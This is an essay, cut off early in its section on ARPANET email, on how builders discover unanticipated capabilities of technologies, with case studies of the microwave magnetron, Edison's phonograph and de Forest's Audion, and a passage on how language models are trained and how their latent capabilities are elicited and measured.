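# Unanticipated capabilities of new technologies and how their builders discover them

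## What counts as an unanticipated capability

An unanticipated capability is something a technology can do that its builders did not predict when they built it. One example is the magnetron's ability to heat food. Engineers built this tube, which generates microwaves, for radar sets that detect distant objects. In 1945 Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American company Raytheon, realised that a magnetron had melted the candy bar in his pocket. Raytheon modified the tube and introduced the first microwave oven in 1947. *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, by Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, describes this as one of many cases in which an old device was found to have a new function.

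Accounts of unanticipated capabilities run from the phonograph of 1877 to the AI models of the 2020s. AI has made such capabilities a concern for governments as well as historians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why their models acquire new capabilities. The accounts are hard to compare, though, because "nobody expected it" sometimes means that nobody had wanted the capability, and sometimes that somebody had described it years earlier but nobody had paid attention.

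### Capability, use and effect

Stories about unanticipated capabilities tend to confuse capabilities with uses and effects. A capability is something a technology can do under some achievable conditions, whether or not anyone has made it do so. Baking soda, for example, can make dough rise and can neutralise some sour-smelling acids. A use is a purpose to which people put a capability. For a long time people bought baking soda mainly for bread, as the Los Angeles Times' *Baking Soda’s Star Rises* recalled in 1994. Then in 1972, according to Arm & Hammer's *about us* page, the company began to promote an open box in the refrigerator as a way to keep food tasting fresh. An effect is a consequence for people or the economy once a use has spread. Within a year, more than half of American refrigerators reportedly held a box, and households were buying baking soda without intending to bake.

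Evidence about one of the three is poor evidence about the others. Sales of baking soda show that the use became common, but they do not measure the capability, which is how much smell an open box removes. A chemist who had measured that capability exactly in 1950 would have learned little about how many American kitchens would keep an open box in 1973, because that depended on an advertising campaign.

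Some unanticipated capabilities are latent, meaning that the existing device or material has them before anyone notices. Baking soda, for example, could already absorb refrigerator smells when people were only putting it in bread. Other capabilities appear only when somebody improves the technology. A capability is latent if a person who knew exactly what to do could get the result from the original, unaltered article. Many real cases are mixtures. The magnetron could heat food before anyone noticed, but Raytheon needed two more years of work to produce an appliance that a cook could use. The distinction matters to builders because every copy they have already sold has the same latent capabilities.

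### Three questions to put to every case

A capability counts as unanticipated if its builders did not predict it, regardless of whether they aimed at it or anyone else predicted it. Those two questions are still worth asking separately, because the builders' aims and other people's predictions often differ from what the builders predicted.

People can expect a result without aiming for it, most plainly in medicine. A doctor who prescribes a drug expects its side effects and weighs them against the benefit, but does not aim to cause them. Engineers can likewise expect a device to do things they never worked towards. A team may also attempt a long shot that it believes will fail, and succeed.

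Prediction is usually a matter of degree. A drug company may know several plausible uses for a new molecule and choose one of them when it applies for approval. If a use it passed over later turns out to matter most, the company anticipated the use but not its importance. So it helps to record how highly the builders ranked each predicted use and how much money or effort they put into it. The precision of a prediction also matters, because saying that customers will find other uses could apply to almost any product and doesn't predict any particular use.

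Answering the third question requires searching the records of the time. To count how often approved drugs acquire new functions, Andriani and colleagues searched the medical literature for papers, published before each drug reached the market, that linked it to its later use. They found such papers in 26 cases and stopped counting those uses as new. They also searched the companies' patents, which can show what a firm had in mind even if it published nothing. Patents are evidence of what the builders predicted, while papers by outsiders are evidence of what everyone else did. One dated document is enough to show that somebody predicted a use, but the claim that nobody did is only as strong as the search behind it. Going by the candy-bar story as people usually tell it, the answer to the first two questions about the magnetron is no, but the third remains open.

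### Exaptation, and when a cake pan becomes a frisbee

The usual word for an existing thing that takes on a new role, "exaptation", comes from biology. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) objected that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection had built for their present role and for any feature that is helpful now. They kept "adaptation" for the first sense, and used "exaptation" for features that evolved for some other role, or for none, and that organisms later co-opted for their present one.

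Gould and Vrba's main example is the feather. In a common scenario, which they did not vouch for, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers along the arms then helped those animals catch insects, and only later helped them fly. The black heron of Africa now also spreads its wings to shade shallow water so that it can see fish. At each stage, a structure that selection had shaped for one use became the starting point for the next.

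In the same paper, Gould and Vrba called feathers on a running dinosaur "preaptations" for flight, meaning possible exaptations not yet realised. A latent capability is the technological counterpart. They also expected that a co-opted structure would rarely suit its new role perfectly, so "secondary adaptations" would follow, as when feathers changed in shape and arrangement once birds were flying. Raytheon's modification of the magnetron was the technological equivalent of a secondary adaptation. Gould and Vrba's term "effect" could mislead, because it means the service an exapted feature performs for its owner, which is closer to a use than to an economic consequence.

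In technology, exaptation means using an existing feature or artefact for a function that nobody designed it to perform. Calling a use an exaptation implies that the designers did not aim for it, but leaves both questions about prediction open, since a manufacturer may foresee that customers will find their own uses for a product.

It is less obvious when a new function begins. Andriani and colleagues test the idea on five made-up versions of the story of a cake pan that became a flying toy.

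| What happens | Is it an exaptation? |
|---|---|
| A designer imagines using a cake pan as a flying toy | No |
| Children play by throwing cake pans at each other | Uncertain |
| A seller offers unmodified cake pans as flying discs, at a profit, and customers buy them | Yes |
| A designer reshapes the pan and so invents the frisbee, but does not sell it | No |
| The frisbee goes on sale and creates a new niche in the toy market | Yes |

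The verdicts follow from the rule that a new use counts only if it affects market demand. Andriani and colleagues treat demand as the economic equivalent of fitness in biology, where a co-opted feature has to improve its owner's fitness. Imagining a toy or keeping a prototype on a shelf doesn't change what anyone buys, but selling the pans as discs does, even though the pans are unchanged. The children are the hard case because they may have been throwing the pans as they would throw snowballs, without making use of the pans' ability to fly, and no clear threshold separates that from playing frisbee. Andriani and colleagues deliberately leave intention out of the rule because it is notoriously difficult to measure.

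Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, argue for the opposite rule. They want to reserve "exaptation" for cases in which somebody deliberately gives a thing a new function, as carnival performers in Trinidad did in the mid-twentieth century when they made steel drums out of 55-gallon oil containers. They reason that biologists have largely neglected the word because most traits serve several purposes and every trait descends from an earlier version that did something else, so all adaptations are exaptations on a strict reading. People who make things usually have a purpose in mind, which makes it much easier to say what an object was originally for. On this view, one would settle the case of the children by finding out what they meant to do.

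Both rules are useful, but demand is a late sign of a capability for anyone studying how it was discovered. The pan could fly in all five variants. Someone foresaw the flying toy in the first, and someone may have discovered it in the second, but sales changed only in the third and fifth. The market rule dates when a use catches on, which suited Andriani and colleagues because they needed to count new uses across a whole industry.

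### What makes a technology usable

A technology is usable when it is cheap, reliable and simple enough for people other than its builders to try it on their own problems. Children can throw cake pans, for example, because the pans are cheap and already in the house. A technology doesn't become usable on a single date, because price, reliability and ease of use improve separately and different people need different amounts of each. A device that fails half the time may be usable for a hobbyist but not for a hospital. In 1945, radar engineers could use magnetrons, but almost no cooks could.

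Drugs show the steps unusually clearly. Before approval, the company and its trial investigators decide who takes a new drug and for what. After approval in the United States, any doctor can prescribe it, including for purposes the regulator has not assessed. Andriani and colleagues observe that this greatly widens the range of people who experiment with it. Patients with other illnesses and different physiologies start taking the drug. People still cannot use it as freely as baking soda, because they need a prescription and the money to pay for it. It is therefore better to ask who can use a technology than whether it is usable yet.

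### How a language model learns, and how people test it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to perform language tasks, such as answering questions or summarising. Its core is a neural network, a set of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's weights, and training the model means adjusting them.

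The first stage, pre-training, has a narrow objective. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. After each wrong or low-confidence prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The process runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not necessarily follow instructions.

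Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, selected set of material, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of the model's outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or an automated check, for example of whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers then build the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The chat window is a large part of what makes a model usable for people who do not program.

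Pre-training rewards a language model only for prediction, so in one sense its developers did not directly train almost all of its other abilities, though they may still have expected them. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) finds it unsurprising that these models learn grammar and facts, since their training text is grammatical and contains sentences such as "the capital of Italy is Rome". Nolfi does find it surprising that they can infer what the characters in a story believe, and says this surprised the developers too. Nolfi also claims that no one had previously imagined such a remarkable range of abilities, but does not support this with a search of earlier predictions, which is necessary to answer the third question.

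"Emergent" has two senses in this literature. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to capabilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict. Researchers who compare models of different sizes use it for an ability on which smaller models score near zero and larger ones score well above zero. An ability can be emergent in this second sense even if someone predicted it.

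A prompt is the input a user gives a model, such as a question, an instruction, some worked examples or an image. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a skill that appears only when a request is reworded was already latent in the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools such as a calculator or a web browser, or further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only by explicit training. A skill that appears after further training is harder to classify, because a small amount of training may only bring out what the model had already learned in pre-training.

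The same paper counts a capability as present only if the model's average score across a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline, even when someone rewords the questions slightly. That standard suits a claim that a model is dependable, but it is too strict for a history of discoveries, where a skill that appears under only one peculiar wording still counts if users can find the wording and repeat it.

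A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people commonly treat such a score as a direct measurement of capability, when it is an inference that rests on assumptions about what it means to be capable at the task. If the test questions were in the training text, the score will be too high. The score can also be too low, because a model may have a capability without displaying it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes this distinction from philosophers who separate competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. On their account, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when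 it "tried". A poor score may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers' prompts and tools failed to bring it out.

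## The phonograph, 1877 to the 1890s

The phonograph, the first machine that could record sound and play it back, began as an aid to taking dictation. In July 1877 the American inventor Thomas Edison was trying to improve the telephone at his laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey. He spoke into a diaphragm, a thin plate that vibrates with the voice, and a small point fixed to its centre made a trail of dents in waxed paper moving beneath it. When his assistant Charles Batchelor pulled the paper through again, the dents shook the diaphragm and produced something like speech. Batchelor recalled that "Mary had a little lamb" came out as "ary ad elll am", in a journal that the National Park Service's *Origins of Sound Recording* reproduces.

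Edison explained what this was for in a note of 18 July. A spoken message would come in at 100 words a minute, and a copyist would play it back slowly and write it out at 25. Patrick Feaster, in *Things Enough for So Many Dolls to Say*, finds no sign that Edison had any other use in mind until 23 November, when he drew up a list that began with dolls that would speak, sing and cry. In December, Batchelor and Edison illustrated the list with a sketch of an organ-grinder's phonograph.

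Edison first showed a machine outside the laboratory in early December. It recorded on a sheet of tinfoil wrapped around a grooved, hand-turned cylinder. A month earlier, in a note quoted in Constituting America's *August 12, 1877*, Edison had expected a cylinder one foot long to hold about 200 spoken words, or two minutes of speech at the July speed. The sound was recognisable only if the operator cranked steadily. The foil was fragile and awkward to handle, and Edison hoped that a better playback point would let each sheet survive 50 to 100 playings. According to Recording History's *Edison's Invention of the Phonograph*, small machine shops made about 600 of these phonographs in 1878 to demonstrate the principle. Edison later admitted that they sacrificed distinctness for loudness so that a large room could hear them.

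### Edison's forecast of 1878

Edison set out his expectations in *The Phonograph and its Future*, published in the May–June 1878 issue of the North American Review. He confined himself to what was "actual" or "probable" and left the merely possible to the newspapers. But he doubted that anyone could separate the probable from the possible for an invention so young, because "to-morrow a trifle may extend it almost indefinitely".

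Edison's list of proposed uses began with letters and other dictation. He then listed books read aloud for blind people, the sick and anyone whose hands were busy, followed by lessons, music, and recordings of dying relatives' voices. Other uses depended on making copies from a metal master, including talking books, musical boxes, dolls, and clocks that would announce when it was time for the family to eat lunch and for a lover to go home at ten. The last use was keeping a permanent record of telephone calls.

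Music comes under the fifth heading in that article. History of Information's *Edison Describes Future Uses for his Phonograph* gives a numbered list that puts music fourth and dates it to 1878, but the list is Edison's own summary from ten years later. The order of a list is weak evidence of how he ranked the uses, and his plans for the machine are better evidence. He called dictation its "main utility" and said that he was designing the standard model for that purpose. This model would have a flat plate driven by clockwork, and he calculated that one sheet of foil ten inches square could hold some 40,000 words, 200 times as many as the cylinder he had sketched in November.

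Edison was still confident about music. He expected that a friend could sing into the phonograph on a morning visit and the recording could delight guests that evening. He also expected a musical box to reproduce the voice of the opera star Adelina Patti, and thought only the sound quality was still lacking. He foresaw a trade in recordings as well, because a spoken book would sell for enough to pay its reader well.

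Edison's assistants had taken down whole newspaper columns from the machine without losing a word. Only the quality of the voice suffered, and Edison dismissed that as "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus". This was fair for business letters, but someone buying a recording of the singer Adelina Patti would be paying mostly for the quality of her voice.

### From the office to the saloon

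The clockwork machine Edison had built early in 1878 seems not to have worked well in practice, and his shop went back to simple hand-cranked cylinders. The Edison Speaking Phonograph Company, formed to exploit the invention's serious uses, therefore had no office machine to sell. Feaster recounts that by that autumn the company's income came mainly from entertainment and novelty. This was early evidence against Edison's ranking, but not strong evidence, because audiences were paying for the novelty of hearing a machine talk. The market for a curiosity was soon satisfied, as Millard and Carlson (1987) note in *A History of Edison's West Orange Laboratory 1887-1931*, and Edison turned to electric light.

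Two inventors in Washington, Chichester Bell and Charles Tainter, brought Edison back to the phonograph. They replaced the foil with wax, which lasted longer, and exhibited their "graphophone" in 1886. They offered Edison a half share in a joint company, with all his experimental costs paid. He refused, called them pirates, and began work on his own wax machine. Bell and Tainter's company and Edison both aimed at business users, so the preference for dictation was not his alone. He had already designed several office machines, including the stock ticker and an electric copying pen, and his business contacts were eager for a dictation machine.

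In June 1888 Edison announced in *The Perfected Phonograph* that the predictions of 1878 "are now verified". The new machine had a quiet electric motor, a battery that lasted about six weeks, and a wax cylinder that held 800 to 1,000 words. Much of the design was meant for office use. A blade shaved off old dictation so that the user could record on the same cylinder 15 or 20 times, and a typist could press one key to pause the playback and another to repeat a passage.

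By "verified" Edison meant that the phonograph could now do everything he had listed. The public had not yet had a chance to use it for those purposes. He gave entertainment a larger place than he had in 1878, describing people ordering cylinders of songs, piano music and whole operas to play at home. He also proposed "pay stations" where anyone could hear a cylinder for a few cents, but he meant them for people who had received a spoken letter and had no phonograph. In the same year, according to Millard and Carlson, he told his lawyer that a coin-in-the-slot amusement phonograph was among his ideas worth patenting. An employee named Wangemann was already experimenting with recorded music in the laboratory, with phonographs, a piano and sometimes a four-piece orchestra.

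The North American Phonograph Company divided the distribution rights among 33 local companies. The New York Times' *A Scientific Marvel* reported that phonographs recorded the proceedings verbatim at the local companies' first convention, in Chicago in May 1890. But according to the Canadian Antique Phonograph Society's *The Development Of Cylinder Records*, there were only 19 local companies by 1891, and none had made a profit from business machines. The count of 19 may be too low, since it is also the number of companies represented at that year's convention, and 22 sent delegates in 1893.

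Louis Glass, who managed the Pacific Phonograph Company in San Francisco, found another source of income in November 1889, when he installed a coin-operated phonograph in the city's Palais Royale Saloon. Sound & Vision's *Flashback 1889* describes an ordinary Edison machine fitted with a coin mechanism and four sets of listening tubes, like stethoscopes. Each set took its own five-cent coin, so four people could pay to hear the same song. Collectors Weekly reports that the machine took in $1,000 in six months. If that is right, customers paid for about 20,000 listens, or some 110 a day.

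Others quickly copied the idea. In February 1890 a company with $1,000,000 in capital stock formed in New York to make and lease such machines, according to the New York Times' *A Nickel Brings the Phonograph*. By November the Columbia company, which held another of the local territories, had more than 100 of them in drugstores, hotels and stations. Its president called them profitable in a letter reprinted in the Phonograph Monthly Review (1931). Early in 1891, *A New Automatic Phonograph*, in the trade journal The Phonogram, reported about 750 of the older model "from Maine to Montana", a few of which took as much as $24 in a day.

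Those figures come from people with machines to lease, and not every customer was happy. That February, a St. Louis newspaper ran a story headlined "Automatic Robbers" about coin phonographs that did not work properly. But according to accounts in The Phonogram, operators changed the records daily, and receipts rose or fell with the quality of the recordings. This suggests that novelty was not the only attraction, since people who came only to marvel at a talking machine would have cared less about what was on the cylinder.

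At the 1891 convention, the companies learned that as many as a third of all cylinder machines were used purely for entertainment. Most still had some other use, but the profit was in entertainment, so the suppliers turned to it. In 1892 the North American company advertised its own list of musical records in The Phonogram, and Columbia offered about 200 selections by the United States Marine Band.

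### Whether Edison foresaw recorded music

Edison had thought of singing dolls before his mechanic, Kruesi, built the phonograph, and within six months he had described both home recordings of songs and a musical box with an opera singer's voice. The popular claim that he "did not foresee" music is therefore false of the machine he showed the world. It fits only the four months after July 1877, when he had the principle but no finished machine. American Heritage's *Phonography* is more careful and correctly says that he invented the phonograph primarily for dictation and not for music, but this describes his aim rather than what he foresaw.

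So recorded music is not an unanticipated capability by the definition used here. Edison predicted it, although he did not aim at it when he began and it was at most a secondary aim in 1888. Other people had predicted it too by the late 1880s at the latest, when an article reproduced by Bunk defended the idea that the phonograph would bring music and plays to the public at almost no cost. Newspapers may well have predicted it in 1878. In May of that year, the Chicago Tribune's *The Future of the Phonograph* remarked that the press had already speculated "to the verge of the wildest imaginings".

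Edison listed so many uses that one was likely to succeed, even if others failed. The dolls at the top of his 1877 list did not go on sale until April 1890, and one report called them a disappointment in New York. But he had been specific about music, down to the singer, and had expected people to buy recordings. He misjudged how important music would be. A builder can easily miss this kind of failure, because the successful use is on the list, as Edison could point out in 1888, while the design and the sales effort go to a different customer.

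His ranking was reasonable for the tinfoil machine. A dictated letter only has to be intelligible, the sender records it on the spot, and one person may need to hear it only once. A song for sale has to sound good, survive many playings and exist in many copies, and foil was bad at all three. Offices also had an obvious reason to pay for a dictating machine, because stenographers were expensive, according to Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry*.

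The faults of foil cannot fully explain why Edison put dictation first, though. A sheet that held 200 words was not much good for office work either, so he was ranking the uses of a machine he had yet to finish. He expected that machine to reproduce Patti's voice "in all its purity", so sound quality cannot have been his only reason. The ranking was also a guess about who would pay, made by a man who knew the office trade well.

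By 1888 the case for putting dictation first was weaker. Edison wrote that a wax cylinder would play thousands of times without losing clarity, so wear was no longer a problem. Copying still was. He claimed that he could copy recordings cheaply, but Feaster finds that nobody yet had a reliable way to do so in large quantities. So young women sat in stalls reciting nursery rhymes into recorders, over and over, to supply the talking dolls, and the Columbia company recorded the Marine Band every day.

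Selling music to households would have taken a great many cylinders, while a coin machine needed only about one a day for everyone in the saloon. This is probably a large part of why recorded music first made money in public places. The coin slot also gave limited use of the phonograph to people who could never have bought one or maintained its battery and needle. They could not record anything, but they could choose whether to spend another nickel, and operators could gauge demand by counting the coins. Edison had no such measure in 1878, when exhibitors decided what the public heard.

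Dictation eventually found a market, and Edison's business was still bringing out new office phonographs in 1905. The coin trade proved to be a step toward home sales. The New York company with the million-dollar capital filed for dissolution in December 1894. A Boston firm had opened in March of that year with coin machines as its main income, but its other lines soon overtook them, according to Talking Machine World (1909). By early 1897 a New York dealer was advertising in The Phonoscope, another trade magazine, a graphophone with a brass horn and six records for $25, the price of 500 songs at a nickel each.

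## The Audion, a radio detector that proved to be an amplifier

Lee de Forest, an American radio inventor, added a third electrode to a glass tube in late 1906 and patented the result as a detector, a device that makes radio signals audible. He called it the Audion. About six years later, he and several other people found that it could also strengthen weak currents considerably and generate new ones. Those abilities made it the basis of long-distance telephony and later of radio broadcasting, which the engineers who improved the tube were not working towards. Unlike Edison, who knew that his phonograph could play music, de Forest does not seem to have realised for years how good an amplifier he had, even though he had been looking for one when he made the Audion.

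### How the tube works

The Audion evolved from the light bulb, as the National MagLab's *Audion* explains, and has three metal parts inside the glass. One battery heats a filament until it glows and gives off electrons, which carry negative charge. A second battery keeps a metal plate positive, so the plate attracts the electrons. As they cross the gap, a current flows around the plate circuit, which includes an earphone. The grid, a bent wire with spaces that electrons can pass through, sits between the filament and the plate.

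A negative charge on the grid turns some of the electrons back, so the plate current falls. When the grid becomes less negative, more electrons get through and the current rises. The incoming signal only has to change the charge on the grid, because the second battery supplies the energy for the plate current. A grid that stays slightly negative also collects almost no electrons, so it takes almost no power from the signal. The Audion can therefore amplify a weak signal by using its voltage to control a much stronger current, which rises and falls in step with it.

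Radio receivers needed a detector because radio currents alternate too fast for an earphone to follow. The spark transmitters of the time sent these currents in short bursts. In the usual Audion receiver, electrons built up on the grid during each burst and leaked away afterwards, so the plate current dipped once per burst and the listener heard the bursts as a tone. Edwin Armstrong, a young engineer at Columbia University in New York, described this process in *Operating Features of the Audion* (1914). In a second paper, *Some Recent Developments in the Audion Receiver* (1915), he added that the tube was at the same time copying the radio-frequency signal into the plate circuit, where ordinary receivers made no use of it.

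### What de Forest wanted and what he expected

In 1900 de Forest noticed that the gas lamp in his room dimmed whenever he set off a spark coil, and he thought the flame was responding to radio waves. When he shut the coil in a closet, the lamp stopped flickering, because it had been responding to the noise. He still suspected that hot gas would respond to radio waves, and he moved from open flames to the thin gas around a filament in a bulb. He told this story in a lecture to electrical engineers on 26 October 1906, later printed as *The Audion* (1907).

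The tube in the lecture had no grid yet. De Forest thought that radio signals acted on its ions, atoms that have gained or lost electrons, but admitted that he had "no completely satisfactory theory". He called the tube a relay because the signal controlled energy from a battery instead of driving the earphone directly.

A day earlier he had applied for a patent on a *Device for amplifying feeble electrical currents*. In most versions, the weak current would move an electrode inside a gas-filled bulb. It might pull a strip of platinum foil towards the filament, which would cool the gas slightly and change a larger current. In one version, the weak current acted directly on the ions without needing to move anything else.

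The grid appears in de Forest's next important patent application, *Space telegraphy*, filed in January 1907. The stated purpose was to make detectors more sensitive, and the application claims the tube only as an "oscillation detector". De Forest had found by experiment that the grid helped, but he declined to explain why because any explanation would be "merely tentative".

His *System for amplifying feeble electric currents*, filed that June, uses an electric arc to generate rapid oscillations. A weak telephone current varies their strength, and a grid Audion detects the varying oscillations. The Audion could also have generated the oscillations and amplified the telephone current, but de Forest used the arc for both.

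So the builder did aim at amplification. He also predicted that a gas-filled tube with three electrodes could amplify, though he mostly expected it to work in another way. The June patent suggests that he did not expect much amplification from the grid tube itself. Generating oscillations is a better example of an unanticipated capability, since none of these patents proposes using an Audion for it.

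It is harder to tell whether anyone else predicted these abilities. Other inventors certainly expected some kind of tube to amplify. *The Origin and Development of Radiotelephony* (Espenschied, 1937) mentions an Austrian and German design with its own grid, and a mercury-vapour tube under development at the American telephone company. These designs show that others were interested in a tube that could amplify, but not that anyone had foreseen what de Forest's tube could do.

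### Amplification, 1911 to 1913

According to Pestrikov (2019), the few people who used the Audion from 1907 to 1911 used it only as a detector. It was expensive and burned out quickly. White, in *Audion and Vacuum-tube Receiver Development (1907-1916)*, quotes a 1908 magazine article describing it as "quite unreliable" and a 1909 handbook expressing doubt that it would ever be widely used.

From 1911, de Forest worked for the Federal Telegraph Company in California, which came to use Audions as amplifiers as well as detectors. Gas in the tubes interfered with amplification. At about 20 to 30 volts, electrons hit the gas atoms hard enough to knock other electrons loose, which makes the plate current unsteady. At higher voltages the tube glows blue and stops working. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeForest Radio Co. v. General Electric Co* (1931), Justice Stone found that de Forest had noticed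 the glow and had some bulbs pumped out again while they were very hot. By August 1912 the company was running amplifiers at 54 volts.

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company wanted such a device for its repeaters, the amplifiers that strengthen a fading voice signal along a telephone line. It had committed to a transcontinental service for the San Francisco Fair, according to the court opinion in *General Electric Co. v. De Forest Radio Co*. That autumn de Forest and an associate demonstrated the Audion to the company's engineers. The Audion amplified speech, but it filled with blue haze when the voice signal was at all strong.

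Harold Arnold, one of the company's engineers, had recently come from a laboratory that studied electrons. When he first saw an Audion, on 14 November 1912, he said at once that a better vacuum would make it steady and powerful enough for transcontinental telephony. He had such a tube working in 1913. In 1915, according to Espenschied, the company's engineers used up to 500 improved tubes together to send speech by radio from Virginia to Paris.

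### Armstrong and feedback

Armstrong was still a student when he found a way to get far more amplification from an ordinary Audion. He did much of the work in his bedroom in Yonkers, New York, according to the court opinion in *Armstrong v. De Forest Radio*. In a 1921 account quoted on the web page *Regeneration*, he recalled that connecting a small condenser, a component that stores charge, across the earphones sometimes made signals slightly louder. This suggested that there were radio-frequency currents in the plate circuit, and he could not explain why they were there.

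In the summer of 1912 he decided to tune the plate circuit to those currents by adding a coil. As he enlarged the coil, a station in Massachusetts grew louder than he had thought possible. Then its familiar tone suddenly turned into a hiss. Reducing the coil slightly brought the tone back, and moving his hand near a condenser brought back the hiss. The same web page dates his note "Great amplification obtained at once!" to 22 September.

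The coil had caused feedback, in which part of a device's output returns to its input. *Great Discovery of Edwin H. Armstrong*, a newspaper article, gives an ordinary tube's amplification as 5 to 15 times. Suppose a tube amplifies 10 times, so a signal of 1 at the grid produces 10 in the plate circuit. If 9% of this returns to the grid in step with the signal, it adds 0.9. The tube amplifies that as well, and 9% of the result adds another 0.81, and so on. The additions shrink, and the total at the grid approaches 10, so the output approaches 100.

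| Share of output returned | Total signal at the grid | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 2 | 20 |
| 9% | 10 | 100 |
| 9.9% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | Keeps growing | Grows until the tube reaches its limit |

At 10%, each trip around the loop returns as much as went in, so the current keeps going even if the original signal stops. The tube is now an oscillator, and with an aerial it can transmit. Armstrong's set was touchy because going from 9% to 9.9% multiplies the output by ten.

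Real tubes limit the gain, but Armstrong still reported amplifying weak signals about 100 times with one ordinary Audion, using feedback at both radio and audible frequencies, and about 1,000 times with two tubes. At Columbia he could hear stations as far away as Honolulu with a single-tube receiver.

For his 1914 paper, he measured how the tube worked by varying the grid from −10 to +10 volts and recording the plate current at each step. Across the working range, the current rose as the grid became more positive. He also tested a tube with a plate on each side of the filament but a grid on only one side. Less current reached the plate behind the grid, because electrons had collected on the grid and were repelling others.

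In 1915 Armstrong credited his receivers mainly to a proper understanding of this curve. In 1921 he gave more credit to trial and error, and wrote that the new effect was at first as obscure to him as the Audion itself. Both accounts may be partly right, since he noticed the condenser's effect while investigating the tube. But the measurements probably did more to explain feedback, and to let other engineers design with it, than to lead him to it.

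### The patent fight

De Forest, Armstrong, Irving Langmuir of General Electric and the German engineer Alexander Meissner all claimed to have discovered the feedback circuit independently, on dates within about a year of one another. De Forest claimed the earliest date, relying on a notebook entry of 6 August 1912. His assistant, Van Etten, had drawn a circuit that connected an Audion's output to its input, and recorded "a beautiful clear tone" while they were working on a telephone repeater. The tone was audible, so the tube was oscillating at a much lower frequency than a radio wave.

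Armstrong received a patent in October 1914 and won the early rounds in court. But de Forest won an appeal in Washington and received two patents of his own in 1924. The last case was formally against a small manufacturer, whose costs Armstrong paid. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in de Forest's favour in *Radio Corporation of America et al. v. Radio Engineering Laboratories, Inc* (1934).

According to Linda Hall Library's *Lee de Forest* (2019), the outcome was that de Forest had made the circuit first, even if he did not recognise its significance. De Forest claimed that he had also understood at once that the same circuit could produce radio frequencies. The court found some support for this, including evidence that he discussed the possibility with his assistants that August and a notebook entry from April 1913 about receiving a radio station with the circuit. But he did not apply for a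 patent until March 1914, a delay he blamed on lack of money, more immediately profitable work and the belief that he had no rivals.

The court held that anyone challenging an issued patent needs clear evidence, and that an inventor is entitled to uses he had only dimly grasped, so it did not have to decide exactly what de Forest had understood. The ruling settled who owned the circuit, but it is weaker evidence about who first recognized its uses. By July 1914, de Forest's company was making an Audion transmitter that covered frequencies from 60 to 1,000,000 cycles per second, according to Electrical World's *High-Frequency Oscillating Transmitter for Wireless Telephony* (1914).

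### Whether a wrong theory hid the amplifier

Much of what the Audion could do was possible before anyone discovered it. Armstrong got his first results by adding a coil to a standard Audion receiver, so other owners could have done the same. But his bulb may have been better than those of 1907, because de Forest had at some point switched to a more stable filament metal. A telephone repeater that could handle strong speech also needed Arnold's improved vacuum.

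In *The Audion and De Forest* (1954), a letter to the magazine Wireless World, Armstrong blamed the delay on de Forest's theory. De Forest had taught that positive and negative charges on the grid both reduced the current. If this were true, the plate current could not follow a signal up and down, and the tube would be useless as an ordinary amplifier. Armstrong argued that people believed the theory and so never studied the tube, although anyone with a voltmeter and a few other simple instruments could have started to find out how it worked.

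Some evidence supports this. In *The audion-detector and amplifier* (1914), de Forest observed that hardly anyone had published independent research on the Audion since 1906, though he added that pending patents had kept him from describing some versions in detail. He was still defending his view of the grid in print in 1915. But Armstrong was writing four decades after the events, about a man he had fought in court for twenty years, and he named no one who had considered using the tube as an amplifier and dropped the idea because of the theory. De Forest's belief in gas did not stop him from patenting a gas-filled amplifier in 1906 or from removing gas from his bulbs by 1912.

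The evidence against the tubes is better, because it includes complaints from 1908 and 1909, when people were trying to use them. Armstrong's explanation of de Forest's readings also weakens the point about the voltmeter. He wrote in 1915 that ions in a gassy tube could charge the grid to three volts positive without any battery. An experimenter who then connected a battery of one or two volts, positive side to the grid, would lower the grid's voltage, and the current would fall. A simple measurement on a poor tube could therefore seem to confirm the wrong theory.

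Pestrikov gives another explanation, that de Forest's early telephone amplifier failed because de Forest set the grid's steady voltage for radio signals instead of audible ones. He would have been less likely to make this adjustment error if he had had an accurate curve.

Poor tubes probably better explain why so few people used the Audion before 1912. The theory may have mattered more to how long the tubes stayed poor, since an inventor who thinks gas makes a tube work has little reason to remove all of it. A little gas did make the detector more sensitive to weak signals, which encouraged this belief. But the physics needed to correct it was already in print, since researchers had described the advantages of a high vacuum in 1905 and 1910, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1931. Arnold knew that work and his employer needed a repeater, and he saw what to change the first time someone showed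 him the tube.

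## Electronic mail on the ARPANET

The ARPANET was a computer network that the U.S. Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened in 1969 so that researchers could use one another's machines. Within a few years, electronic mail had become one of its most popular uses. The head of the project had named messages as a possible use in a 1967 paper but dismissed them as unimportant, so the popularity of electronic mail was not the complete surprise that histories often describe.

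### What ARPA paid for

ARPA was buying large, expensive computers for laboratories all over the country, and Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, wanted the laboratories to share them. In 1966 he proposed a network to his boss and left 20 minutes later with approval to build it, as Hafner and Lyon recount in *Talking Headers* (1996).

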